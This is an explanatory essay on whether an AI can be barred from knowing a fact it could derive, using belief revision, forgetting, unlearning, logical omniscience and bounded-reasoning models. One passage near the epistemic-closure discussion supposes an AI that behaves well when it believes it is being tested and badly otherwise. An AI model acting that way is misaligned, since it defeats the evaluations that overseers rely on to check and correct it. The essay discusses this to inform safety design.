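Recovery is hard to reject because we still need some principle that stops the AI from throwing away beliefs for no reason. A natural candidate is that the AI may give up a belief only if that belief helps in some way to entail p. For closed sets of beliefs, this seemingly weaker principle and the other postulates together imply Recovery.

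### Removing beliefs from an unclosed set

Hansson and others avoid Recovery by starting from a belief base, a set of basic beliefs that need not include everything that follows from them. The AI deletes beliefs only from the base, and beliefs it merely derived go when they lose their support. Suppose the only belief about George in the base is that he is a mass murderer. To stop believing that he is a criminal, the AI deletes the belief that he is a mass murderer. It had believed "if George is a criminal, then he is a mass murderer" only because it thought he was a mass murderer, so that conditional goes too. When the AI learns that George shoplifted, it concludes that he is a criminal but not that he is a mass murderer.

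The same difference appears in the Ross family example. Suppose the base contains a, b and the rule, and the AI deletes b, "Wyatt's father is Xavier". If someone then tells it that Camila's child is Wyatt, it has no reason to conclude that Wyatt's father is Xavier. An AGM contraction of the closed set would have kept the conditional that leads to that conclusion.

With belief bases, how an AI holds its beliefs matters as well as what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still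 expects Ms Smith to vote in favour, while Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answer to any question about the party or Ms Smith. A designer who only tests an AI's answers could therefore misjudge the effect of removing a belief.

Even with a belief base, the banned fact can return when the AI relearns a premise. If the AI deleted b and then reads Wyatt's birth notice again, it can once more infer p from a, b and the rule. Hansson's replacement for Recovery permits the AI to delete a belief only if that belief completes an argument for p when combined with some of the other original beliefs. So every deleted belief could bring p back if the AI relearned it while holding those other beliefs.

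### Removing more than necessary

Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery while keeping the set closed. Under this method, a belief survives the removal of p only if it ranks above p. In George's case, the AI believes "if George is a criminal, then he is a mass murderer" only because it believes he is a mass murderer, so suppose these two beliefs rank equally. "George is a criminal" follows from "George is a mass murderer" and so ranks at least as high. The conditional therefore doesn't rank above "George is a criminal", and when the AI removes that belief, it removes the conditional too.

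Unfortunately, severe withdrawal also removes many other beliefs. The ranking puts all beliefs in a single order, and removing one also removes every belief ranked no higher, even if the two are unrelated. The encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows at most one of these options. Similarly, if Camila's parenthood is well documented, removing it could also remove the AI's belief about Sloane Lee's job. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible way to contract a closed set without Recovery.

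Rott also proved that the choice between severe withdrawal and the AGM version makes no difference if the AI then accepts that p is false. The disputed conditionals have the form "if p then y", and in standard logic these are true whenever p is false. The choice therefore matters only when the AI gives up a belief without replacing it, which is what a ban requires unless the designer is willing to teach the AI a falsehood.

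### Forgetting a word

Logicians also study an operation called forgetting, which removes part of the AI's vocabulary. In *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, Delgrande (2017) defines the result as everything that follows from the AI's beliefs and doesn't use the forgotten word or symbol.

Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, use a menu to show how forgetting differs from contraction. The AI believes that there will be red or white wine, that fish calls for white, and that beef calls for red. It has no belief about whether there will be fish. Contracting by "there will be fish" changes nothing, because the AI never believed it. Forgetting the symbol for fish removes the rule that fish calls for white wine.

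In propositional logic, a method from George Boole's work of 1854 computes the result. We join all the beliefs into one long sentence, write it once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and put "or" between the two versions. Apply this to a, b and "if a and b, then p":

1. With p replaced by "true", the rule becomes trivial, which leaves "a and b".
2. With p replaced by "false", the rule becomes "a and b are not both true". This contradicts a and b, so the whole version is impossible.
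3. "Either a and b, or something impossible" amounts to "a and b".

The AI keeps both facts about Xavier and loses only the rule. Contraction could have removed any one of the three, but forgetting can only remove the rule. If the AI relearns the rule, perhaps from reading about other families, it will again infer the banned fact from the two it kept.

The rule in this small example mentions only Camila, Xavier and Wyatt, but real rules are general. In 1994, Lin and Reiter worked out how to forget a single fact in a logic that has general rules. For instance, if an AI believes that everyone is a student and forgets whether John is one, it still believes that everyone other than John is a student. For the Ross family, their definition keeps both facts about Xavier, and it keeps the rule about husbands' children for every pair of people except Camila and Wyatt, but that exception points to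 the secret.

The designer could make the AI forget the word "child", which would leave no telltale exception. But then the AI couldn't represent anyone as anyone's child. Forgetting the word might also fail to remove the fact, because it preserves every conclusion that doesn't use the word. If the AI also has the word "parent" and knows how the two words are related, it will still believe that Camila is Wyatt's parent.

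Researchers have not settled how much contraction and forgetting differ. Delgrande argues that contraction concerns what the AI believes about the world, while forgetting concerns the language it can use. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021) support this distinction in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*. They took the properties that Delgrande wants forgetting to have, applied them to whole sentences instead of symbols, and found that only trivial operations satisfied them. But Delgrande also mentions a 2014 account of forgetting single facts that meets the basic AGM postulates. And in the three-sentence example, a contraction that selects {a, b} leaves the same beliefs as forgetting p.

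### From recovery to relearning

Machine unlearning has a problem similar to the one Recovery describes. After a developer makes a language model unlearn a fact, further training on other material can bring the fact back, which researchers call relearning. In terms of belief revision theory, the unlearned model might have kept conditionals that lead back to the fact, and the new training might have supplied the missing premises.

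Researchers have brought the two subjects close together but haven't established that explanation. Becker and colleagues point out that deleting data isn't enough to make an AI system forget information, because a system trained on the data may still be able to infer it. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) treats machine learning as a kind of belief change. *AGM-Bench* tests language models against postulates from AGM, but it covers revision in light of new information and doesn't test Recovery. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) discusses contraction and unlearning as separate lines of earlier work, then studies what models do when someone withdraws evidence in the prompt.

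Work on unlearning has borrowed ideas from logic. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds its tests around inference rules such as modus ponens. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) comes closest to contraction. It proposes making a model unlearn a scientific result together with the lemmas and chains of reasoning that entail it, a collection it calls the "forget-closure". This removes more than contraction, which would break each chain but keep as much of it as possible.

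Relearning is therefore only loosely analogous to recovery. Recovery is a theorem about an ideal reasoner, which regains every lost belief as soon as it accepts p again. But retraining adjusts a network's weights step by step, and may bring back only some of the lost knowledge. A developer also can't avoid the problem by switching to a belief base, because a network has no list of basic beliefs to edit.

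The two also differ in what triggers the return. In AGM, only the content of a new belief matters, not its wording. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similarity of form mattered more than similarity of topic in language models. Training on sentences similar in form to the forgotten material reliably brought it back, even when the topic was different. They attribute this to the way the network processes such sentences, which makes training on them push the weights in similar directions to training on the forgotten material. Training on a sentence of the form "X's child is Y" about two strangers might therefore help to restore "Camila's child is Wyatt", although no conditional connects the two families.

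Finally, Recovery applies only to a belief that has been removed. AGM's Success postulate guarantees that p no longer follows from what the AI believes, but *Unlearning as Ablation* points out that unlearning may only suppress a fact. If a fact returns after a little retraining, the model may never have lost it. In that case, the unlearning would have failed Success, and we wouldn't need a leftover conditional to explain the return.

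## Does anyone know everything that follows from what they know?

The argument against banning a derivable fact rested on the assumption that the AI has already drawn every conclusion from the information it has. No person has done this with what they know; a student can know the axioms of geometry for years without knowing some theorem that follows from them. Yet the standard mathematical theory of knowledge, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use, implies that everyone knows every consequence of what they know.

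### Knowledge as ruling out worlds

The theory describes knowledge in terms of possible worlds, the ways things might be. An agent knows a proposition if it is true in every world consistent with the agent's information. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this approach in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. The yard contains a hen that never stops clucking and no dog, but Zoe can't rule out a dog because the one she worries about never barks. Her information fits two possible worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog because only one of them does.

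The Ross family example needs more worlds. Let a again be "Camila's husband is Xavier", b be "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and p be the banned fact. Each can be true or false, which gives eight worlds. The rule about husbands' children excludes the one world in which a and b are true and p is false.

| What the AI has learned | Worlds still open | Open worlds where p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 |
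| The rule | 7 | 3 |
| The rule and a | 3 | 1 |
| The rule, a and b | 1 | 0 |

Once the AI learns b, no world in which p is false remains, so the AI counts as knowing p without having to work anything out. The theory leaves out the time and effort it takes to draw a conclusion.

### Deriving logical omniscience

The same thing happens with any premises, however complicated the argument. Suppose an agent knows each of several premises, and q follows from them.

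1. Each premise is true in every open world, because that is what knowing it means.
2. So all the premises are true together in each open world.
3. Since q follows from the premises, q is true in every world where they are all true.
4. So q is true in every open world, and the agent knows q.

Knowing everything that follows from what you know is called logical omniscience. In possible-worlds models of knowledge, every agent has it. Truths of logic are true in every world, so agents also know all of them, including those too long for anyone to read.

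A theorist can't avoid this result by changing which worlds an agent can tell apart. That choice does determine whether some other principles hold, such as the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in every model of this kind, an agent who knows q and knows "if q then r" also knows r. To escape omniscience, a theorist has to define knowledge differently or, as Hintikka himself proposed in 1975, allow "worlds" in which logic fails.

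Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven forms of omniscience. Three of them, from the most demanding to the least, are:

- Closure under entailment: the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.
- Closure under known implication: an agent that knows q and knows "if q then r" also knows r.
- Closure under conjunction: an agent that knows "q and r" knows q and knows r.

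If an agent knows everything entailed by all its knowledge taken together, then its knowledge is also closed under known implication and under conjunction. Closure under known implication gives closure under conjunction only if the agent also knows that "q and r" implies q and implies r.

A ban on knowing that Camila is a parent can fail even if the AI, like everyone else, doesn't know every theorem of logic. Suppose p is the banned fact, and the AI knows a, b, and the rule "if a, then if b then p". Closure under known implication takes it to p in two short steps, first from a to "if b then p", and then from b to p.

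The wording of a rule can matter for an AI whose knowledge is closed only under known implication. If the AI knows a, b and the rule "if a, then if b, then p", it also knows p. But if it knows the rule only as "if a and b, then p", it must first combine a and b into a single belief, and closure under known implication doesn't guarantee that it will. The two versions are logically equivalent, so a logically omniscient agent that knew one would also know the other.

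### Keeping a world open

In these terms, a ban on p requires at least one world in which p is false and everything the AI is permitted to learn is true. If the AI knows the rule and learns only a, there is still a world in which Xavier isn't Wyatt's father and Camila isn't Wyatt's parent. If it learns only b, there is still a world in which Camila isn't married to Xavier and isn't Wyatt's parent. If it learns both, no world remains in which p is false.

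If Camila is Wyatt's parent, the designer has to make sure that the AI can't tell the real world from one in which she isn't. The AI may still know that it doesn't know whether she is. In the strictest version of the theory it would, because agents always know what they don't know. Zoe, for example, knows that she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

A necessary truth, such as "83 divides 8051", is true in every possible world, so the designer has no world to keep open in which it is false. The theory also treats a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, and for every necessary truth that is the set of all worlds. "83 divides 8051" and "2 + 2 = 4" are therefore the same proposition under the theory, and nobody could know one without knowing the other.

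One response is that ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance about language. Someone who doesn't know that 83 divides 8051 doesn't know that the sentence "83 divides 8051" expresses a truth. In some possible worlds people use the numerals differently and the sentence expresses a falsehood, and a ban could leave the AI unable to rule out one of those worlds. Soysal defends this response in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, but points out that it still implies people know more mathematics than they do if knowledge is closed under entailment. An agent that knows what the numerals and "divides" mean has enough information to settle whether the sentence is true. Soysal therefore combines the response with a computational model of knowledge.

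Facts about identity raise the same difficulty for privacy bans. The novelist George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. Many philosophers hold that a person couldn't have been someone else, and on that view this fact is true in every possible world. Yet most of the novelist's readers in 1858 didn't know it. To ban an AI from knowing who is behind a pseudonym, a designer would have to allow for a possible world in which the pseudonym belongs to someone else.

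### What the idealisation might describe

Hintikka knew that people overlook consequences. In the 1962 book he justified his logic as an account of what an agent can defend, which may be more than the agent would ordinarily claim to know. Suppose an AI admits that it knows a, b and the rule but says it doesn't know whether p. Someone could walk it through the argument without telling it any new facts about the family. If the AI accepted each step, it would be irrational to keep saying "I don't know", the kind of statement Hintikka called indefensible.

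On this reading, a ban on p fails if someone could make the AI concede p by arguing from what it already admits. A tester could check this by supplying logical steps but no new facts, and the AI would fail even if it had never put the two facts together. The test is demanding, but it reflects a real risk because users can supply those steps too.

Hintikka called ignorance indefensible if the agent would accept an argument that removes it, but this definition doesn't match his logic. Jago objects that almost anyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, yet this isn't a theorem of Hintikka's logic. Conversely, some theorems are too long for any agent to understand, and a logician who rejects a classical rule of inference won't accept an argument that uses it. Requiring only that a proof exists, whether or not the agent would accept it, would make the defence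 circular, because to "know" something would then mean only that someone could prove it from what the agent knows.

Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher, asked in 1991 what the theory idealises. Physicists ignore friction when its effects are small. Ignoring the work of reasoning is different, because a being that already knew every consequence of its knowledge would have no reason to compute anything. For an AI, computation is not a small effect, yet the theory treats a conclusion that takes one step to reach the same as one that takes a million years.

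The idealisation is still useful as a safety margin. If a perfect reasoner can't rule out every world in which p is false, no weaker reasoner can validly deduce p from the same premises, though it might guess p or reach it through a lucky mistake. If a perfect reasoner can rule out all those worlds, the AI has enough information to reach p but may never do so. Stalnaker himself suggested that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, and an AI might likewise use a for some tasks and b for others without ever combining them.

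Isaac Levi defends the theory as a description of what a reasoner is committed to believing. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), he gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked this out. When he does work it out, he fulfils his commitments better, but the commitments themselves stay the same.

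Levi distinguishes three senses in which Jones may believe that Bill is Joe's father, and each gives a different ban:

- Jones's other beliefs may commit him to it. A ban on commitments fails as soon as the AI has the premises.
- He may be disposed to act on it, for instance by including Joe if he invited all of Bill's children to a party. A ban on dispositions fails once the AI would use the fact if the occasion arose.
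- He may show the belief, by saying so or by thinking it to himself. A ban on thoughts fails only when the AI actually does this.

The ban on commitments is the strictest, because an AI that has the premises breaks it even if it goes years without thinking of the conclusion. A ban on thoughts alone conflicts with what Levi expects of a rational agent. He allows that people fall short of their commitments because of limited memory, limited computing power or emotional disturbance, but he thinks they have an obligation to do better. A designer who permits a and b and forbids only the thought of p is relying on the AI not to correct such a failure. An AI that took its commitments seriously would try to work out p.

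Levi's notion of full belief is also narrow in that it can exclude propositions with probability 1. He calls a proposition a serious possibility if it is consistent with everything the agent is committed to (Tamminga 2003, *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*). A ban on full belief in p therefore requires only that "p is false" remain a serious possibility. In Levi's example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game ends is 1, yet it is possible that the coin never lands heads. An AI could thus obey the ban while assigning p a probability of 1. To prevent that, the designer would need a threshold ban as well.

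### Knowing what you have deduced

Philosophers also argue about "epistemic closure", which is easy to confuse with logical omniscience. Logical omniscience is implausible because people overlook consequences of what they know. The dispute over epistemic closure concerns people who notice a consequence and believe it because it follows from what they know. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly states the principle this way: necessarily, if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. Extending the principle to several premises raises further doubts, partly because uncertainty about the premises adds up.

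In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that closure fails even for a single premise. Suppose you see animals at the zoo that look like zebras, in a pen marked "Zebras". It seems that you know they are zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules that the zoo has disguised. But disguised mules would look the same, and you haven't checked. Dretske concluded that you know they are zebras but don't know that they aren't disguised mules.

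Dretske's explanation is that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. Normally these include other animals you might see in a zoo, but not an elaborate fraud. He compared knowledge with explanation. If Brenda was full, that explains why she didn't order dessert. Her not ordering dessert implies that she didn't order dessert and throw it at the waiter, but her being full doesn't explain that.

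Robert Nozick reached a similar conclusion in 1981. He proposed that you know P only if you wouldn't believe P if it were false. You know you have hands, because if you had lost them in an accident, you would have noticed. But if you were a handless brain in a vat, with electrodes giving you exactly your present experiences, you would still believe that you weren't one. On Nozick's account, you therefore know that you have hands but don't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat. Nozick welcomed this result because sceptics argue that you can't know you have hands since you can't rule out the vat, and that argument fails without closure.

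Many critics reply that it is absurd to say "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat." In *The Case against Closure* (2014), Dretske answered that a sentence can sound absurd and still be true. It sounds odd to say a refrigerator is empty but has lots of things in it, yet an empty refrigerator does contain many gas molecules.

A more serious reply shows how much else goes if closure goes:

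1. You know that the animal is a zebra.
2. No zebra is a mule, so "it is a zebra" is equivalent to "it is a zebra and not a disguised mule". If you know one of two equivalent claims and infer the other from it, you know both.
3. If you know a conjunction and infer one of its parts, you know that part. So you know that the animal isn't a disguised mule.

Dretske can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting the principle about equivalent claims or the principle about conjunctions, both of which are very hard to deny. Alspector-Kelly points out that Dretske had accepted both, so his account is inconsistent as he stated it. Nozick rejected the step from a conjunction to its parts, but he accepted the step from "P" to "P or Q", which leads to the same problem. Opponents of closure can respond that it is just as hard to believe anyone could discover that an animal isn't a disguised mule by reasoning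 from its being a zebra. The objection shows that nobody can reject closure for these cases alone and keep every other intuitive principle, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### Does denying closure help a ban?

Dretske's view gives a designer little reason to hope that an AI could deduce the banned fact without knowing it. He never denied that people can learn things by deduction, and he held that closure fails only for what he called "heavyweight" implications, such as that there is a material world or that the past is real. Someone who sees cookies in a jar can know that the jar isn't empty. That Camila is Wyatt's parent is a similarly ordinary fact, so an AI that knew the premises and deduced it would normally know it.

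On Nozick's account, whether the AI knows p depends on what would have been the case if p were false. Perhaps Camila and Xavier would never have married, and the AI would have read different records and not inferred p, so its belief can count as knowledge. Or perhaps Wyatt would have been Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The AI would then have read the same two facts, applied the same rule and still concluded that Camila was his parent, so its belief isn't knowledge. In both cases, p is actually true and the AI believes it, so it would still put Camila on the school's mailing list.

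A ban on knowledge alone would let the designer comply by making the AI's evidence less trustworthy. Philosophers often discuss a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers say this isn't knowledge, because the driver could easily have been looking at a fake. Now suppose someone fills a birth register with forged entries but leaves Wyatt's genuine entry unchanged. An AI that trusts the register reads his entry and correctly concludes that Camila is his mother. By the same reasoning, the AI doesn't know this, but it can still tell everyone who asks, so Camila's privacy is no better protected.

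Denying closure could help more if the AI asserted only what it knew, a rule that some philosophers think people ought to follow. The AI would then keep quiet about any deduced belief that fell short of knowledge. However, the designer would have to get the AI to apply the right theory of knowledge to its own beliefs. The rule would also restrict only what the AI said, so the AI could still act on such a belief, for example by putting Camila on the mailing list without saying why.

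Dretske's view fits one kind of banned fact much better. Suppose a designer wants an AI not to know whether it is being tested, and during ordinary use a customer asks it to book a flight to Lisbon. If a real customer wants the flight, the request isn't part of a test that imitates a customer perfectly. This has the same structure as the zebra and the disguised mule, so Dretske could say that the AI knows what the customer wants but doesn't know that it isn't in such a test. But the designer was worried that the AI would behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and to do that the AI only has to believe, not know, that nobody is testing it.

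## Can a ban hold for a reasoner with limited powers?

No actual AI draws every consequence of the information it has, so a designer might leave an AI the facts about Xavier and the rule about husbands' children, and rely on it never to combine them. Whether this works depends on why the AI would miss the conclusion. It might lack a concept, a rule of inference, enough time or a good enough method. Logicians and computer scientists have modelled all of these failures in bounded reasoners, which are agents that can draw only the consequences their time, memory and methods allow.

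As before, a is "Camila's husband is Xavier", b is "Wyatt's father is Xavier", p is the banned fact, "Camila's child is Wyatt", and the rule is "if a and b, then p".

### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones. Roughly, an agent believes something explicitly if it answers "yes" when asked. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, adds that explicit knowledge is the kind an agent can act on. An AI that believes a, b and the rule already believes p implicitly, and the designer can't change that without removing a premise. But the designer can still demand that the AI not believe p explicitly, which would be useful because an AI that believes p only implicitly won't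 put Camila on the school's mailing list.

To model explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds, in which every claim is either true or false, with "situations". A situation may support a claim, its denial, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes whatever holds in every situation it leaves open. Suppose the AI leaves open a situation that supports a, "not a" and b, but doesn't support p. In this logic the rule means "either a and b are not both true, or p is true", which the situation supports because it supports "not a". So the AI can explicitly believe all three premises without explicitly believing p.

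This is a strange description of an AI that hasn't connected two facts, since such an AI doesn't suspect that Camila both is and isn't married to Xavier. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, doubts that contradictory situations make sense, and reports another objection from the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. In Levesque's logic, an agent that has every basic notion in a logical truth automatically believes that truth, however long it would take to check, so the logic leaves out limits on time. It can describe a ban on explicit belief, but it gives no realistic account of what would stop the AI from drawing the conclusion.

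### Banning a concept

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern base their own proposal on the idea that nobody can have beliefs about a concept without being aware of it. Each agent has an awareness set, a list of sentences. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is on the list and true in every world the agent considers possible.

The list can be arbitrary, so a designer could include a, b and the rule "if a and b, then p" but leave out p. Reichgelt finds this counterintuitive, because the AI would be aware of the rule but unaware of p, which is part of it. We could require that an agent aware of a sentence also be aware of its parts. But then an AI that knew the premises would also know p, since p is true in every world the AI considers possible. To keep the AI from knowing p, the designer would have to take the rule off the list too.

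A more natural version builds the list from concepts. The agent is unaware of exactly those sentences that use a concept it lacks. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, explain that from such an agent's point of view "there is no proposition p". Suppose the AI understands marriage and fatherhood but has no concept of a mother or of someone's child. It can't consider p, the proposition that Wyatt is Camila's child, so it can't infer p however long it thinks. The drawback, as when an AI forgets a word, is that it can't represent anyone as anyone's child.

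This ban ends when someone gives the AI the missing concept. If a user asks whether Camila is Wyatt's mother and explains what a mother is, the AI in the model immediately knows the answer. It needs no new evidence about the family, because the answer was already true in every world the AI considered possible. A tester can therefore break the ban by asking about the banned fact.

The AI might also search for facts it is unaware of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) extends the logic so that an agent can know it is unaware of some facts without knowing which ones. For example, an AI that keeps meeting a word it doesn't understand could look the word up.

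### Leaving out a rule of inference

Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, models an agent as a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules. The agent believes everything it can derive from the base set by applying the rules any number of times. The rules may be incomplete, in which case the agent can never derive some consequences of its base set.

Suppose the AI's base set contains a, b and "if a and b, then p", and its only inference rule is modus ponens. Because it has no rule for joining a and b into a single belief, it will never derive p, however long it thinks.

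Unfortunately, the AI also can't join two beliefs about anything else. The ban is fragile too, because a new premise can replace the missing rule. If a user rewords the conditional as "if a, then if b, then p", the AI can infer p without learning anything new about the family.

The same idea has a more practical use in computer security. Halpern and Pucella describe the standard model of an eavesdropper, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The eavesdropper can split a message into its parts and decrypt a message with the right key, but cannot read an encrypted message any other way. If the key never leaks, no sequence of these steps reveals the contents. This protection can fail against a real eavesdropper, who may have a way to break the encryption that the model omits.

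### Leaving open an impossible world

A mathematical fact is true in every possible world, so a ban on one needs a different approach. Hintikka's solution was to let agents not rule out impossible worlds, in which logic or arithmetic fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent with limited resources may not notice the contradiction in such a world and may think the world is possible.

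Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, who doesn't know whether some number n is prime. We can naturally describe her as leaving open two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it isn't. One of these worlds is impossible, but she can't tell which. Similarly, a designer could ban the fact that 8051 isn't prime, as long as the AI leaves open a world where 8051 is prime.

The ban ends when the AI examines that world closely enough. Halpern and Pucella suggest modelling this with a test that rejects worlds it can show to be impossible. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. A test with more resources rejects more worlds. In our example, an AI that divides 8051 by each prime in turn will find on the twenty-third attempt that 83 divides it.

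The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If we allow all of them, the AI may believe "a and b" without believing a, and nothing in the model implies that the AI can reason at all. Rasmussen argues that a good model shouldn't imply that an agent's knowledge is closed under any rule of inference, but should imply that an agent with a rule and enough resources can use the rule.

An obvious compromise is to allow only those impossible worlds that obey every easy inference. This doesn't work:

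1. Take a world where some premises are true but a consequence of them isn't.
2. Write out a proof of the consequence in which every step is easy.
3. The premises are true in this world and the last line isn't, so there must be a first line that isn't true.
4. Everything that line depends on is true in this world, so the world violates an easy inference.

Therefore, if every easy inference holds in a world, so does every hard one. An agent that considers only such worlds possible is logically omniscient again.

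In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) argues that a rational agent would more plausibly not rule out a contradictory world the larger the smallest proof that exposes the contradiction. There is no sharp cutoff for how large the proof must be, just as there is none for how many sweets a party guest has to take to be greedy. Jago proves that if an agent determinately knows some premises, it never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of them. At most, there is no fact of the matter about whether it knows the consequence.

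This counts against the ban on p. In Jago's system, a proof of only five lines exposes a world where a, b and the rule are true and p is false. Inferring "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B" also takes five lines, and Jago gives it as an example of a trivial inference. If the argument about Camila is trivial too, then a rational AI that determinately knows the premises is never determinately ignorant of p. The designer could at best claim that it is unclear whether the AI is ignorant of p. Impossible worlds are more useful to the designer when the banned fact takes a long calculation to establish.

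### Counting the steps

Rasmussen's own solution is to model reasoning as a process. In this logic, an agent that knows q and "if q, then r" doesn't automatically know r, but it can learn r by applying modus ponens, and each application uses resources such as time. Suppose the AI needs two seconds to join a and b, and three to apply modus ponens. If it has no other way to reach p, a designer could enforce the ban by giving it only four seconds to think.

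Konolige had sketched a similar system that labels each conclusion with the number of steps taken to reach it. Reichgelt points out that the system joins the label to the conclusion with "and", so an agent that can infer q from "n steps and q" can drop the label and keep the conclusion. Reichgelt fixes this by recording the number of steps separately.

A limit on reasoning steps enforces a ban on p only if the limit is lower than the number of steps in the shortest derivation of p. Let Rₙ(K) be the set of facts that an AI can derive from K with at most n applications of its rules, and let d be the number of applications in the shortest derivation of p from K. If n ≥ d, the AI can carry out that derivation, so p is in Rₙ(K). If n < d, the AI can't complete any derivation of p, so p is not in Rₙ(K).

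For the banned fact about Camila, d is about 3. The AI has to put the three names into the general rule, join a and b, and apply modus ponens. The designer must keep the limit below this number, which is difficult because the AI can get around the limit in several ways:

- It can save its work. An AI that takes only one step per question but remembers its conclusions can reach p by the third question. Rasmussen's logic assumes that agents remember what they learn, but a designer could erase the AI's notes after each question.
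- It can learn shortcuts. If it comes to treat "a husband's children are his wife's" as a single step, d falls to 1.
- It can receive a more convenient premise. A newspaper report that Camila married Xavier, Wyatt's father, joins a and b for it.

Some facts require no inference. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) set aside limits on computation and ask what any agent must know, however poor its reasoning. They argue that anyone who knows Jones is horrendously late already knows that Jones is late, because the second fact is part of the content of the first. In the same way, an AI that knows Camila is Wyatt's devoted mother already knows that she is his mother. Limiting an AI's reasoning therefore can't keep it from knowing a banned fact that is part of another fact it knows.

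Hawke and colleagues also show that making an inference can cause someone to lose knowledge. Beth knows a theorem because a reliable tutor told her about it, and believes a second because of a professor who is mistaken. When she proves that the two theorems are inconsistent, she reasonably stops believing the first, and so no longer knows it. In the same way, an AI with misleading evidence that Camila has no children might derive p and then doubt the birth notice. This could protect the banned fact, but only because the AI had been misled.

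### Finding the derivation

If p is in Rₙ(K), a short enough derivation exists, but the AI still has to find it. Suppose the shortest derivation has 12 steps, the AI has 20 options at each step, and only one sequence works. There are then 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. Good guidance that leaves only 2 plausible options at each step reduces the number of sequences to 2¹² = 4,096.

| How the AI searches | Sequences to try | Time at a million per second |
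|---|---|---|
| 20 options at each step | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 130 years |
| 20 options, working from both ends | 128 million | about 2 minutes |
| 2 options at each step | 4,096 | about 4 milliseconds |

In the second row, the AI works six steps forwards from the premises and six steps backwards from p, then looks for where the two searches meet. This requires 2 × 20⁶ sequences if there are also 20 options at each backward step. The AI can work backwards only if it knows which conclusion to aim for, and a user provides that by asking about p. If the user supplies the whole derivation, the AI only has to check 12 steps.

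The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how safe a ban is. The slowest and fastest searches in the table are both for a 12-step derivation, but the slowest takes a trillion times as long. An AI can learn which steps are promising by working on other problems of the same kind, so training without any mention of the Ross family may still make it feasible for the AI to derive p.

### What an algorithm can compute

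In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi define knowledge by what an agent can compute, without assuming that it applies rules of inference. They divide an agent's state into its data and its algorithm. Given a sentence, the algorithm answers "Yes" if it finds that the agent knows the sentence is true, "No" if it finds that the agent doesn't know this, and "?" if it can't tell. The agent explicitly knows the sentence only if the answer is "Yes".

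Having information is different from having the skill to use it. An expert and a novice at blackjack may have the same information but use very different algorithms, so the expert knows things that the novice doesn't. A ban on p holds only if the AI's algorithm never answers "Yes" when asked about p. The ban can therefore fail if the AI acquires a better algorithm, even if it learns nothing new about the family.

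The designer also cannot always decide whether to restrict the data or the algorithm, because the boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. Halpern and colleagues point out, for example, that we can treat a decryption key as data or as part of the decryption procedure.

Some computations are out of reach for any practical algorithm. Artemov and Kuznets (2009) give two examples in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*. A logically omniscient agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White has a strategy that never loses, and one that knew the product of two primes would know both primes.

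Artemov and Kuznets turn this into a test. A logic of knowledge avoids omniscience if, for every valid claim that an agent knows F, an algorithm can find a proof of F in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The standard logics of knowledge fail this test unless P = NP. Justification logics pass it. Their claims have the form "t is a justification for F", where t records how to build the proof, so the claims are longer but the proof is easy to find.

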